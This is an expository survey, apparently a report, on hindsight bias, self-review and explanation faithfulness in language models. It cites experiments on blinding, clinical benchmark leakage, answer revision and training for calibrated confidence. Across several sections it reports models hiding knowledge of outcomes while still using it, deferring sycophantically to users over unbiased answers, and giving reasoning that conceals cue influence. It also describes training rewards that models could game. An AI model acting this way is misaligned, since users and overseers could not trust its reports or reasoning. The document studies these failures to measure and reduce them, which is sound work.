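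GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the remaining facts, but labelled only 38% of all the facts as known. It was still right on 61% of those it labelled unknown. Discarding the facts it labelled as known would therefore leave many outcomes that it could identify.

Qian and colleagues then told the models to assume it was the last day of the month before the one in question, and to answer as they would have on that day.

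| Model | Claims to know the outcome, without and with the date | Right answers, without and with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |

In three of the four models, stating an earlier date almost eliminated claims of knowledge but did not change accuracy. Told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing what Intel's shares would cost at the end of January, then "predicted" the correct price, $55.51. It had four options, so it could have picked this one by luck, but luck could not explain 75% accuracy across the whole set.

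The denials need not be dishonest, since a person who recognises the right option without being sure of it might also call it a guess. The claims were also somewhat informative, as GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it said it knew. But in a test of foresight, the model's awareness of what it knows makes no difference, because the outcome affects its answer either way.

Developers' stated cutoffs are also an imperfect guide. Llama 3.3 70B's stated cutoff is December 2023, but its accuracy fell to about chance after the middle of 2021. This error is on the safe side, because a tester who trusts the stated date will only discard usable cases.

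### When the information is in the prompt

If information is in the prompt, a tester can delete it and ask again to see what the model would have answered without it. Nobody can do this for knowledge the same model gained in training. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used this method to check, case by case, how well models simulate ignorance. One experiment hid a person's race and gender, and a second hid which side of a dispute the user was on. Neither hid outcomes, so the results apply to hindsight only by analogy.

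The cases were 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a blinded version that omitted both and used "they" instead of "he" or "she". GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B answered yes or no to every version.

Christian and Mazor measured each answer in logits. A logit score here is the natural logarithm of the odds of yes against no:

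logit = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

A score of 0 means the model is evenly split, and a score of 1 means it gives yes a 73% chance. Each further logit multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the blinded answers to the same cases.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The full case, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
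| The full case, told not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| The full case, told to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| The full case, asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| The full case, then a redacted version to answer instead | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction increased the distance, and the one most like a hindsight question increased it most. For GPT-4.1, that instruction raised the average distance from 3.85 logits, which changes the odds by a factor of about 47, to 9.24 logits, a factor of about 10,000. If the blinded model is evenly split, a distance of 3.85 is enough to move the probability of yes to 98% or 2%. But if the blinded model is nearly certain, even a large distance may not change its yes or no, so these figures don't show how many decisions flipped.

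The same instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, so a tester who compared only those averages would have seen an improvement. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 had favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. Errors like these can cancel out across many cases even if the model is wrong in each one. The near-zero average shifts that Jhang found when models had to set an outcome aside could hide the same problem.

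The last row of the table is the most relevant to blinding a model within one conversation. Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the case without race and gender, supplied a correct rewrite as its reply, and told it to imagine it had never seen the original. Differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. The original case remained in the conversation, so it could still influence the answer.

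### Sending the question to a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor also gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model and returns its reply. In one case, GPT-4.1 had to say whether it would have published a picture if it had not known the photographer's race and gender. It sent the copy a prompt that included the relevant details but left out race and gender. The copy received only that prompt, so the missing facts could not influence its reply. GPT-4.1 then read the reply and gave the user its final answer.

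With no instruction about race or gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B never used it. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race or gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases but Qwen2.5 7B in only 8%. Telling the models not to discriminate had almost no effect.

The models' redactions were also unreliable. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but when it was told to ignore them, a third of its prompts revealed the gender through a pronoun. Sometimes a model sent the facts of the case but left out the question, as if the copy had read the earlier conversation.

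Christian and Mazor therefore ran a separate test in which they showed each model a correctly redacted prompt and the copy's reply before it answered. Both models mostly followed the copy's reply. Their answers were closer to the blinded answers than when they had no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

Overrides were easier to see in the second experiment, which used 60 disputes such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning. Both models favoured whichever side the user claimed. The copy's prompt called the two sides "Person D" and "Person Q" and did not identify the user. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 85%. GPT-4.1 did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%).

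Christian and Mazor call these overrides knowing sycophancy, since the model had seen an unbiased answer and rejected it in the user's favour. The evidence doesn't show that the sycophancy was knowing, because the model still had the user's side in its context when it decided whether to accept the copy's answer, and the original bias could have affected that decision too. On either reading, the practical remedy is to report the copy's answer directly, without letting the unblinded model revise it.

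### Case summaries written after the diagnosis

A fresh copy of the model can still pick up hindsight from the evidence if whoever wrote or selected that evidence knew the outcome. The best measurements of this come from medicine, where researchers build tests of diagnostic models from old hospital records. The case a model reads usually comes from notes that doctors wrote after the diagnosis.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) compared several versions of the same emergency admissions. One contained what staff had recorded when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint and vital signs, plus earlier medical history. Another was the kind of summary that test builders use. A model writes it from the hospital's notes, and it is supposed to cover only the time before admission. The third was the patient history from the discharge summary. Four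 fairly small models read 1,053 cases and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

They were right in 25.4% of cases with the arrival record, 39.7% with the summary and 45.3% with the discharge history. Zhu and colleagues found these gaps while exploring the data, so they set a rule in advance and repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients. Accuracy was again higher than with the arrival record, by 11.1 percentage points with the summary and 18.1 with the discharge history.

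Test builders usually guard against hindsight by removing the name of the diagnosis. This did not help. Accuracy dropped a little for every version of the text, but the gaps between versions stayed the same. Many other words point to the answer. For example, "melena", the medical term for black stools that contain blood, suggests bleeding in the gut. Builders also often use a model that knows the diagnosis to make up results for tests a patient never had, and they commonly worry that these results will reveal the answer. Telling the model the diagnosis had little effect, making the laboratory results more revealing by 1.4 percentage points at most.

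The gap in accuracy is only an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. A patient may have mentioned the black stools on arrival, in which case any doctor at the bedside would have known about them. Or a doctor who already knew about the bleeding may have picked out that detail when writing the discharge summary. The database has no bedside notes from the time of arrival, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. The data also come from a single US centre.

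Choosing which facts to include can matter a great deal, even when every fact is true. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had a model diagnose 181 cases by requesting facts one at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. When it instead chose three facts after reading the whole case without the diagnosis, it was right in 73.5%. Requests often returned nothing new, but when the number of facts was equal, choosing them after reading the case still gave 63.0% accuracy. Ling uses "hindsight" for this retrospective choice of evidence, so the study doesn't measure hindsight bias or the effect of summaries. All 181 were also cases that the model could solve when it saw everything. Still, the result suggests that someone who compiles the evidence afterwards can make an outcome look much more predictable.

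*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rebuild a case as it unfolded. A model splits the hospital notes into single events, each with the day the information became available and a quotation that must match the notes word for word. If the timing of an event is uncertain, the system under test sees it only on the latest plausible day, so a dating error hides information rather than leaking it. The rebuilt case excludes doctors' opinions, plans and diagnoses.

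The same study shows where blinding becomes difficult. The judge (another model) had to know the patient's final diagnosis to rate how dangerous each decision was. Chen and colleagues gave it four rules against hindsight. It had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, accept defensible alternatives, forgive a missed diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support, and count serious harm only where there was a credible consequence for the patient. These rules are sensible, but they require the judge to disregard something it knows, and the experiments above give reason to doubt that such instructions fully work. The physicians who checked the judge's ratings also knew the final diagnosis. The study's main finding, that 55.2% of hospital cases with an acceptable final diagnosis included a potentially harmful decision along the way, may therefore reflect some hindsight.

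### A procedure for freezing and redacting evidence

Suppose a regional bank failed on 14 March, and a model says the collapse was only a matter of time. (The case and its numbers are invented.) A reviewer can check whether the evidence available in February supports this claim as follows.

1. **Freeze the evidence.** Choose a date, such as 28 February. Collect documents by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, for example everything published about the bank since 1 January. Use the original documents and go by the date on which each became public. Leave out anything with an uncertain date that might be later, and any later account of what happened in February.
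2. **Redact it.** Remove comments that someone added afterwards, and giveaways such as a file name with "collapse" in it. Delete the words completely. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, a text classifier became better at guessing the diagnosis (52.5% against 49.1%), because the placeholder was itself a clue.
3. **Query a fresh copy.** Open a new conversation with no memory and no web search. Provide the evidence and ask how likely the bank is to fail by 31 March. Ask separately about other outcomes, such as a takeover, and about similar banks that survived. Repeat each question several times and average the answers.
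4. **Compare.** In further new conversations with the same evidence, add that the bank failed and ask for the hindsight estimate, which gives the hindsight shift. Then compare the original explanation with the foresight estimate.

Suppose the blinded copies give the bank a 12% chance of failing and similar banks 9%, while copies told about the failure estimate that they would have given it 31%. The hindsight shift is 19 points, and the February evidence gives no support to "only a matter of time". If the blinded copies had given this bank 80% and the others 9%, the phrase would have been an exaggeration with some basis.

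The reviewer should use the blinded copies only to judge how foreseeable the failure was. To explain what caused it, the reviewer can use a model that has read everything, including documents from after the failure.

Withholding the outcome from the input doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training. If the bank's failure was in the news before the training data ended, a fresh copy may recognise the bank even under a false name. The safest cases are events that happened after the training data ended and private events, such as a software failure that nobody outside the company wrote about.

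For public events, the reviewer can ask the model dated factual questions on the same subject and find the date after which its accuracy drops to chance. *HindsightBench* (2026) estimates both hindsight and the effective end of knowledge for 15 models from their behaviour on dated decisions. Its main measure changed when the same model ran at a different numerical precision, so the reviewer needs to test the version that will do the work.

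Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a given date, which would keep them from learning what happened later. Those Qian and colleagues tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters and scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs, so they are too weak to stand in for a well-informed forecaster.

Hindsight can affect a model's estimate even when the event is private. A model trained after a wave of bank failures may have learned how quickly depositors can leave, which a forecaster working before that wave might not have appreciated. Its blinded estimate would then reflect today's general knowledge, and could overstate how predictable a bank's failure was at the time.

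## Having a model review its own earlier answer

The simplest way to check an answer is to ask the model that gave it to review it. In an ordinary chat, the model can still see its earlier answer. It may defend the answer because it is its own, or abandon it because someone objects, even if the objection contains no evidence. Experiments since 2025 have found both of these opposite errors in the same models. A change that reduces one can make the other worse, so anyone testing such a change has to count the right answers lost as well as the wrong answers corrected.

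### Sticking with a visible answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated the two errors with a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers calculated its confidence in each option from its token probabilities. In the second turn, the model read advice attributed to another language model and gave a final answer. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and could set its stated accuracy (from 50% to 100%).

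They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. In half of the conditions the answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each condition. On average, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The table breaks this down by type of advice. The last two columns compare the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence it should have had, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. A positive number means overconfidence.

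| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% (implied by the averages) | 0% | +0.1 points | +21.0 points |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% | +5.1 points | +9.0 points |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30.0 points | +8.6 points |

The first row is the clearest evidence of choice-supportive bias. The model received no advice, so it had no new information about the city. Yet seeing its own answer made it 21 points too confident, and it never changed that answer.

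Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. So it reread the question, but still left an obvious mistake uncorrected in about a quarter of cases.

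The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own. They are probably right, but the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have encouraged Gemma to discount the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* supports their conclusion, since the models it tested became less overconfident when their answer appeared in the user's message.

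Three other models also changed their answers less often when they could see those answers. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rate fell from 42.6% to 18.1%.

### Giving disagreement too much weight

The same experiment measured how strongly models react to advice. Bayes' rule gives the confidence a model should have after hearing from an adviser of known accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues divided the actual change by the change that the rule prescribes:

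overweighting ratio = observed change in confidence ÷ change in confidence under Bayes' rule

Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The adviser had a 30% chance of picking A if B is correct, and a 70% chance if A is correct. The model's confidence in B should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, a drop of 17 points. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence changes by exactly this amount.

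With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B had a ratio of 2.58 for opposing advice but only 1.1 for supporting advice. In the example, the ratio of 2.58 would mean a drop of about 43 points, to 37%, and a switch to A. GPT-4o had similar ratios (2.44 and 1.08), and Gemma 3 27B reacted even more strongly to opposition (3.40 and 1.26). Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

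Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer to others. They did not test this, and general deference would not explain why models gave roughly the right weight to supporting advice.

Hiding the first answer is safest when the review contains no outside opinion. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low with the answer hidden but only 8.6 points too high with it visible, because the overconfidence from seeing its answer partly offset its overreaction to the advice. However, showing the answer doesn't reliably protect a model from pressure. GPT-4o gave in to opposing advice 83.8% of the time with its answer visible and 87.9% with it hidden.

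### Justifying a choice that was swapped

When Gemma left a planted wrong answer uncorrected, it accepted a choice it had never made. People do this too, and psychologists call it choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

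*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a preprint, repeated the experiment with the kind of judgement that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the one they thought was better. On four trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

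One person had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply instead, which called Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate. Only 21% of the explanations described the swapped reply, as this one did. Another 34.5% described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). Some people may have written down the reasons they remembered without reading the page closely. The 91% figure therefore measures how often people failed to object, and post-hoc rationalisation was less common than that.

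Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose a reply and gave its reasons. The next message praised the model for preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Most models were far better than people at spotting the swap, but they had the advantage of seeing their original choice and reasons in the conversation.

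In another version, each model first gave only a letter, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although its original letter was still visible to it. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, and fell in one, while six still rejected nearly every false claim. Wu concludes that some models had caught the swap only by matching the claim against their earlier text. The results fit that conclusion, but a model that didn't have to give reasons may also have chosen less carefully. The term "choice blindness" implies that a model that accepted the claim failed to notice the swap, but it may have noticed and accepted the claim out of politeness to the user.

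Open pressure changed models' answers far more often than a false claim did. When a user correctly named the model's choice, then said without giving a reason that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error invalidated the test for the other two. Many pairs had no clearly better reply, so switching was not always a mistake. But if a model agrees nine times out of ten whichever reply the user prefers, the user learns almost nothing from its agreement.

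### Beliefs that exist before any answer

Hiding a model's earlier answer does not remove what led the model to it. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied this in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. For each multiple-choice question, they first measured the probability the model gave each option when it answered without reasoning. They counted a belief as strong if nearly all the probability was on one option. Then they had the model reason step by step.

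On a set of common-sense questions, when Mistral's initial belief in one option was strong, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and usually ended at that option. Some of this is sensible, since an easy question needs little discussion and a strong belief is often correct. But it is harmful when the model is confidently wrong, because the reasoning then seldom corrects the error.

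Wan and colleagues also gave OLMo's reasoning to Mistral and Mistral's to OLMo, on questions where the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the reading model favoured. Models with strong beliefs followed the reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases, and those with weak beliefs in 57% to 83%. This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models overreact to disagreement, but they gave the model only a verdict with a stated accuracy, whereas Wan and colleagues supplied an argument with no claim about the source's reliability. Wan and colleagues also used different, fairly small models.

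In a fresh conversation, the same model won't justify an earlier answer that isn't in its context, but it will probably start with the same beliefs, so its review is not an independent opinion. Supplying relevant facts may help. On one set of questions, step-by-step reasoning improved Mistral's accuracy by 7.4 points when the prompt included the facts needed to answer, and by 3.5 points when it didn't. For Llama, the improvements were 5.7 and 2.6 points. Including the facts did not increase the improvement for OLMo.

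### Counting the right answers lost

Early tests of "think again" prompts showed that a model that corrects its mistakes may also change its right answers. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, whether 250 arguments were logically valid, then told it to think again carefully. It changed 98% of its wrong answers, so a user who sent the prompt only after spotting a mistake would have thought it excellent at correcting itself. But it also changed 83% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%.

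A model asked to double-check its answer may change it because the request itself suggests that the answer was wrong. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its handler. When they told the model that they always ask it to double-check, it changed its answers less often.

Two preprints count both kinds of change in newer or more varied models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 publicly downloadable models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Neither study gave the models outside information between their first and second answers.

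Zhang defines the recovery rate as the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and the harm rate as the share of right answers that it overturns. Together with the starting accuracy, they determine the result:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

The first two rows of the table come from Zhang. The last two come from Stav and colleagues, who report changes as shares of all questions, so their figures have been converted to the rates used in the first two rows.

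| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions about a text | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 points |

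The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The smaller one changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones (44 of 230), but its score still rose a lot because it started with so few right answers. The larger one spoiled only one right answer in 18 and ended up scoring slightly worse. A review is therefore riskier for a model that is usually right. The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low for school mathematics, so the format of its first answers may have lowered it, and part of the gain may come from getting a second attempt.

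The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that a second look is more worthwhile when answers are easy to check. In the logic task, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a formula. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Across all five models, reviews turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these questions, compared with up to 13.25% on the other question sets. In a word game with no definite right answer, Claude replaced its first clue 99% of the time and scored slightly lower. Stav and colleagues also found that reviews helped more on kinds of question whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), though other models had rated how easy the answers were to check.

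An explanation of why a bank failed is hard to check by substitution. But some of its claims can be checked, such as whether the bank held long-dated bonds, and a model should be better at reviewing those claims than the overall explanation.

Zhang also compared five ways to request a review, using eleven models and the same first answers to yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The prompt labelled neutral lowered it the least, though it favoured the first answer by telling the model to keep it unless the text clearly contradicted it. Prompts that pushed harder for a change overturned more right answers without correcting enough wrong ones to compensate. Zhang gives no margins of error for this comparison.

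Across all the tasks, automatic review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang could recheck only two of the 82 against complete matched records, so the exact count may be wrong. Even so, the results vary widely enough to justify testing a review prompt on the model and task it will be used for.

### Setting up the review

A reviewer can make four choices to reduce both errors. Nobody has tested all four together, or any of them on explanations of known events.

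| Choice | What researchers have tested | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the first answer | Kumaran and colleagues removed it within the same conversation, which eliminated the extra confidence | The model became more vulnerable to opposing advice |
| Attribute it to another source | Kumaran and colleagues found no choice-supportive bias when another model was named as the source | They tested one wording, on short factual questions |
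| Use a fresh conversation | Christian and Mazor tested it for hiding race, gender and the user's side, not for reviewing answers | The copy has the same underlying beliefs |
| Word the request neutrally | Zhang, and Pawitan and Holmes, found fewer harmful or unnecessary changes | Average accuracy still fell in Zhang's comparison |

The first two choices suit different kinds of review. To find out whether the model would reach the same conclusion again, the reviewer can hide the explanation, ask for a new one from the same evidence and compare the two. To find faults in the explanation itself, the reviewer has to show it to the model, and should present it as someone else's. The user is a poor choice of source because models tend to side with users. Calling it "an explanation from a report" is enough, and avoids inventing an author.

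For the invented website outage, a reviewer could open a new conversation, paste in the logs and write: "A report says an expired certificate caused this outage. List the log entries that support or contradict this. Then say whether the logs establish the cause, rule it out or leave it open." This wording doesn't reveal the reviewer's opinion and lets the model leave the question open. By contrast, "Are you sure? I think it was the database" encourages the model to drop its answer and agree with the reviewer.

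To test the prompt, the reviewer should use failures with known causes, submitting a correct explanation for half and a plausible wrong one for the rest. A prompt that rejects 90% of the wrong explanations is of little use if it also rejects 80% of the correct ones. As with rival explanations, the control is to have the model explain each failure again from scratch.

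## Training models to give accurate explanations and confidence

Training changes the model itself, so users don't have to repeat a prompt in every conversation. The developer scores what the model writes and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In direct comparisons, training has improved explanations and stated confidence far more than prompts have. After training, models were much more likely to say that a planted cue had changed their answer, and on one set of factual questions their stated confidence came close to their accuracy.

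A model learns whatever raises its training score, which may not be what the developer wanted. The studies below trained models on exam questions, mathematics, trivia and chat requests, and none tested whether a model became better at explaining events whose outcome it already knew.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Counterfactual Simulation Training rewards a model for explanations that let an observer predict its answers to altered questions, a property called simulatability. In the preprint *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had the most success with planted cues, such as a line in the prompt giving the user's preferred answer. Each round of training has five steps.

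1. **Make pairs of questions.** Take a question with two possible answers and add a cue. The comparison question is the same one without the cue.
2. **Run the model on both.** Record its reasoning and answer with the cue, and its answer without it.
3. **Test the reasoning.** Another model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. As a baseline, the simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning.
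4. **Rewrite reasoning that fails.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly.
5. **Train on the results.** Make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The last step adjusts the model to lower this quantity:

loss = −R × [ln p(faithful text) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p(unfaithful text))]

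Here p is the probability the model gives to a recorded piece of reasoning and its answer. R is the example's weight, which is 5 if access to the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and says she thinks the answer is no. The model, gpt-oss-120b, answers no, but it answers yes when her opinion is left out. Before training, its reasoning noted her opinion, then justified "no" by saying that taking a doughnut is a minor matter. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would say yes, but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still answered no, so training had not made it less deferential, but a reader could now see that it was deferring to her.

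On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of error in one score:

detection score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers not flagged)

A simulator that always reports influence, or never does, scores 0. Across four sets of questions, training raised the score by 31 to 48 percentage points. For Qwen3 235B, training raised it by 36 points, compared with 11 for the best prompt, which described the test to the model.

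The improvement carried over to new cues and new subjects. After gpt-oss-20b was trained on general exam questions, its detection score rose from 0.55 to 0.90 on science questions and from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical ones. Accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. Hase and Potts put the cost of a small version of the method at about $6.25.

### Where the training fails

The method works poorly for cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. Training on cues in favour of an answer raised Qwen3 235B's detection score from 34% to 72%. Training on cues against an answer raised it only from 53% to 57%, even though the model learned its training examples perfectly.

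Gains were also small, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when the comparison question changed in less predictable ways, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four sets of questions, the simulator improved just as much when it saw no reasoning, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to guess. A model can therefore earn this reward by behaving more predictably, without explaining itself any better.

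A further experiment suggests why the less predictable changes were harder. Hase and Potts put the cue only in the comparison question, so the model had to explain how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It had to guess which cue would appear, and might discuss a marked answer when the test involved a professor's opinion. A model explaining a bank failure has a similar problem. One reader may want to know what would have happened if interest rates had been lower, and another what would have happened if depositors had been calmer, and no short explanation can cover every such question.

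The reward can strengthen the influence of cues, which it is meant to expose. The reasoning usually helps the simulator only when the cue has changed the answer, so these examples get the extra weight, and training on them reinforces the changed answer as well as the admission. A weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in the larger models, but Hase and Potts warn that a higher weight can increase it. The model would then get more reward by deferring to users more often and saying so.

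### Rewarding admissions or consistency directly

A simpler approach is to train a model on reasoning that mentions the cue. Verbalisation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, does this by having a model rewrite reasoning that conceals a cue's influence, then training on the rewritten text. In a comparison by Hase and Potts, it raised the detection score by 5 points, while their own method raised it by 27. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

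A model rewarded for admitting that a cue influenced its answer could earn the reward by mentioning every cue it sees, whether or not the cue mattered. Someone who reads "I was influenced by the professor" under every answer can't tell which answers to distrust. The developer therefore has to check some admissions by asking the same question without the cue, and penalise the false ones. These checks are also needed if the model makes its admission in a separate report after the answer. Scoring the report separately would at least let the model admit to a shortcut without losing any reward for its answer.

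Bias-augmented consistency training, introduced in 2024, is meant to remove a hidden influence on the model's answer instead of revealing it. Suppose a model answers A, but switches to C when the prompt says that a professor favours C. The developer trains it to give its original reasoning and answer A even when the professor's opinion is in the prompt. If this works, the opinion no longer affects the answer, so the explanation doesn't need to mention it.

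But the reward only compares the model with itself. If A was wrong, or if the original reasoning was already a rationalisation, training will make the model repeat the fault more reliably. It could also teach the model to ignore good evidence, such as a professor's opinion on a physics question. Explanation-consistency fine-tuning, another method from 2024, trains a model to reason about related questions in ways that agree with its first explanation. A model can also achieve this consistency by giving the same false account of its reasoning every time.

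### Training models to describe their own computations

Researchers can also measure what happens inside a model and train it to report the measurements. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* for three kinds of fact: what information a pattern of activations represents, how changing activations affects the output, and which words in the prompt influenced the answer.

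As a hypothetical training example for the last of these, suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application. When researchers delete the applicant's postcode, the recommendation changes. When they restore the postcode and delete the job title, the model still recommends rejection. They then train the model to report that the postcode affected its answer and the job title did not.

After training on tens of thousands of such examples, models could answer new questions of the same kinds. A model trained to explain its own computations generally did better than another model trained to explain those same computations, even a much more capable one. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this advantage only partly to the model's access to its own internals. Nisbett and Bellows found no such advantage when people explained their own judgements.

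A model trained this way learns to reproduce the output of the measuring tool, including its mistakes. If deleting a word changes the answer only because the sentence no longer makes sense, the model will still learn to report that word as a reason for its answer. The reports are also much narrower than an ordinary explanation. A report that the word "bonds" affected a model's answer doesn't show that bonds caused a bank to fail.

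### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

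Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of exactly p. The average is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory rewarding honest confidence does not reduce accuracy.

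Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
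| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates each answer | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

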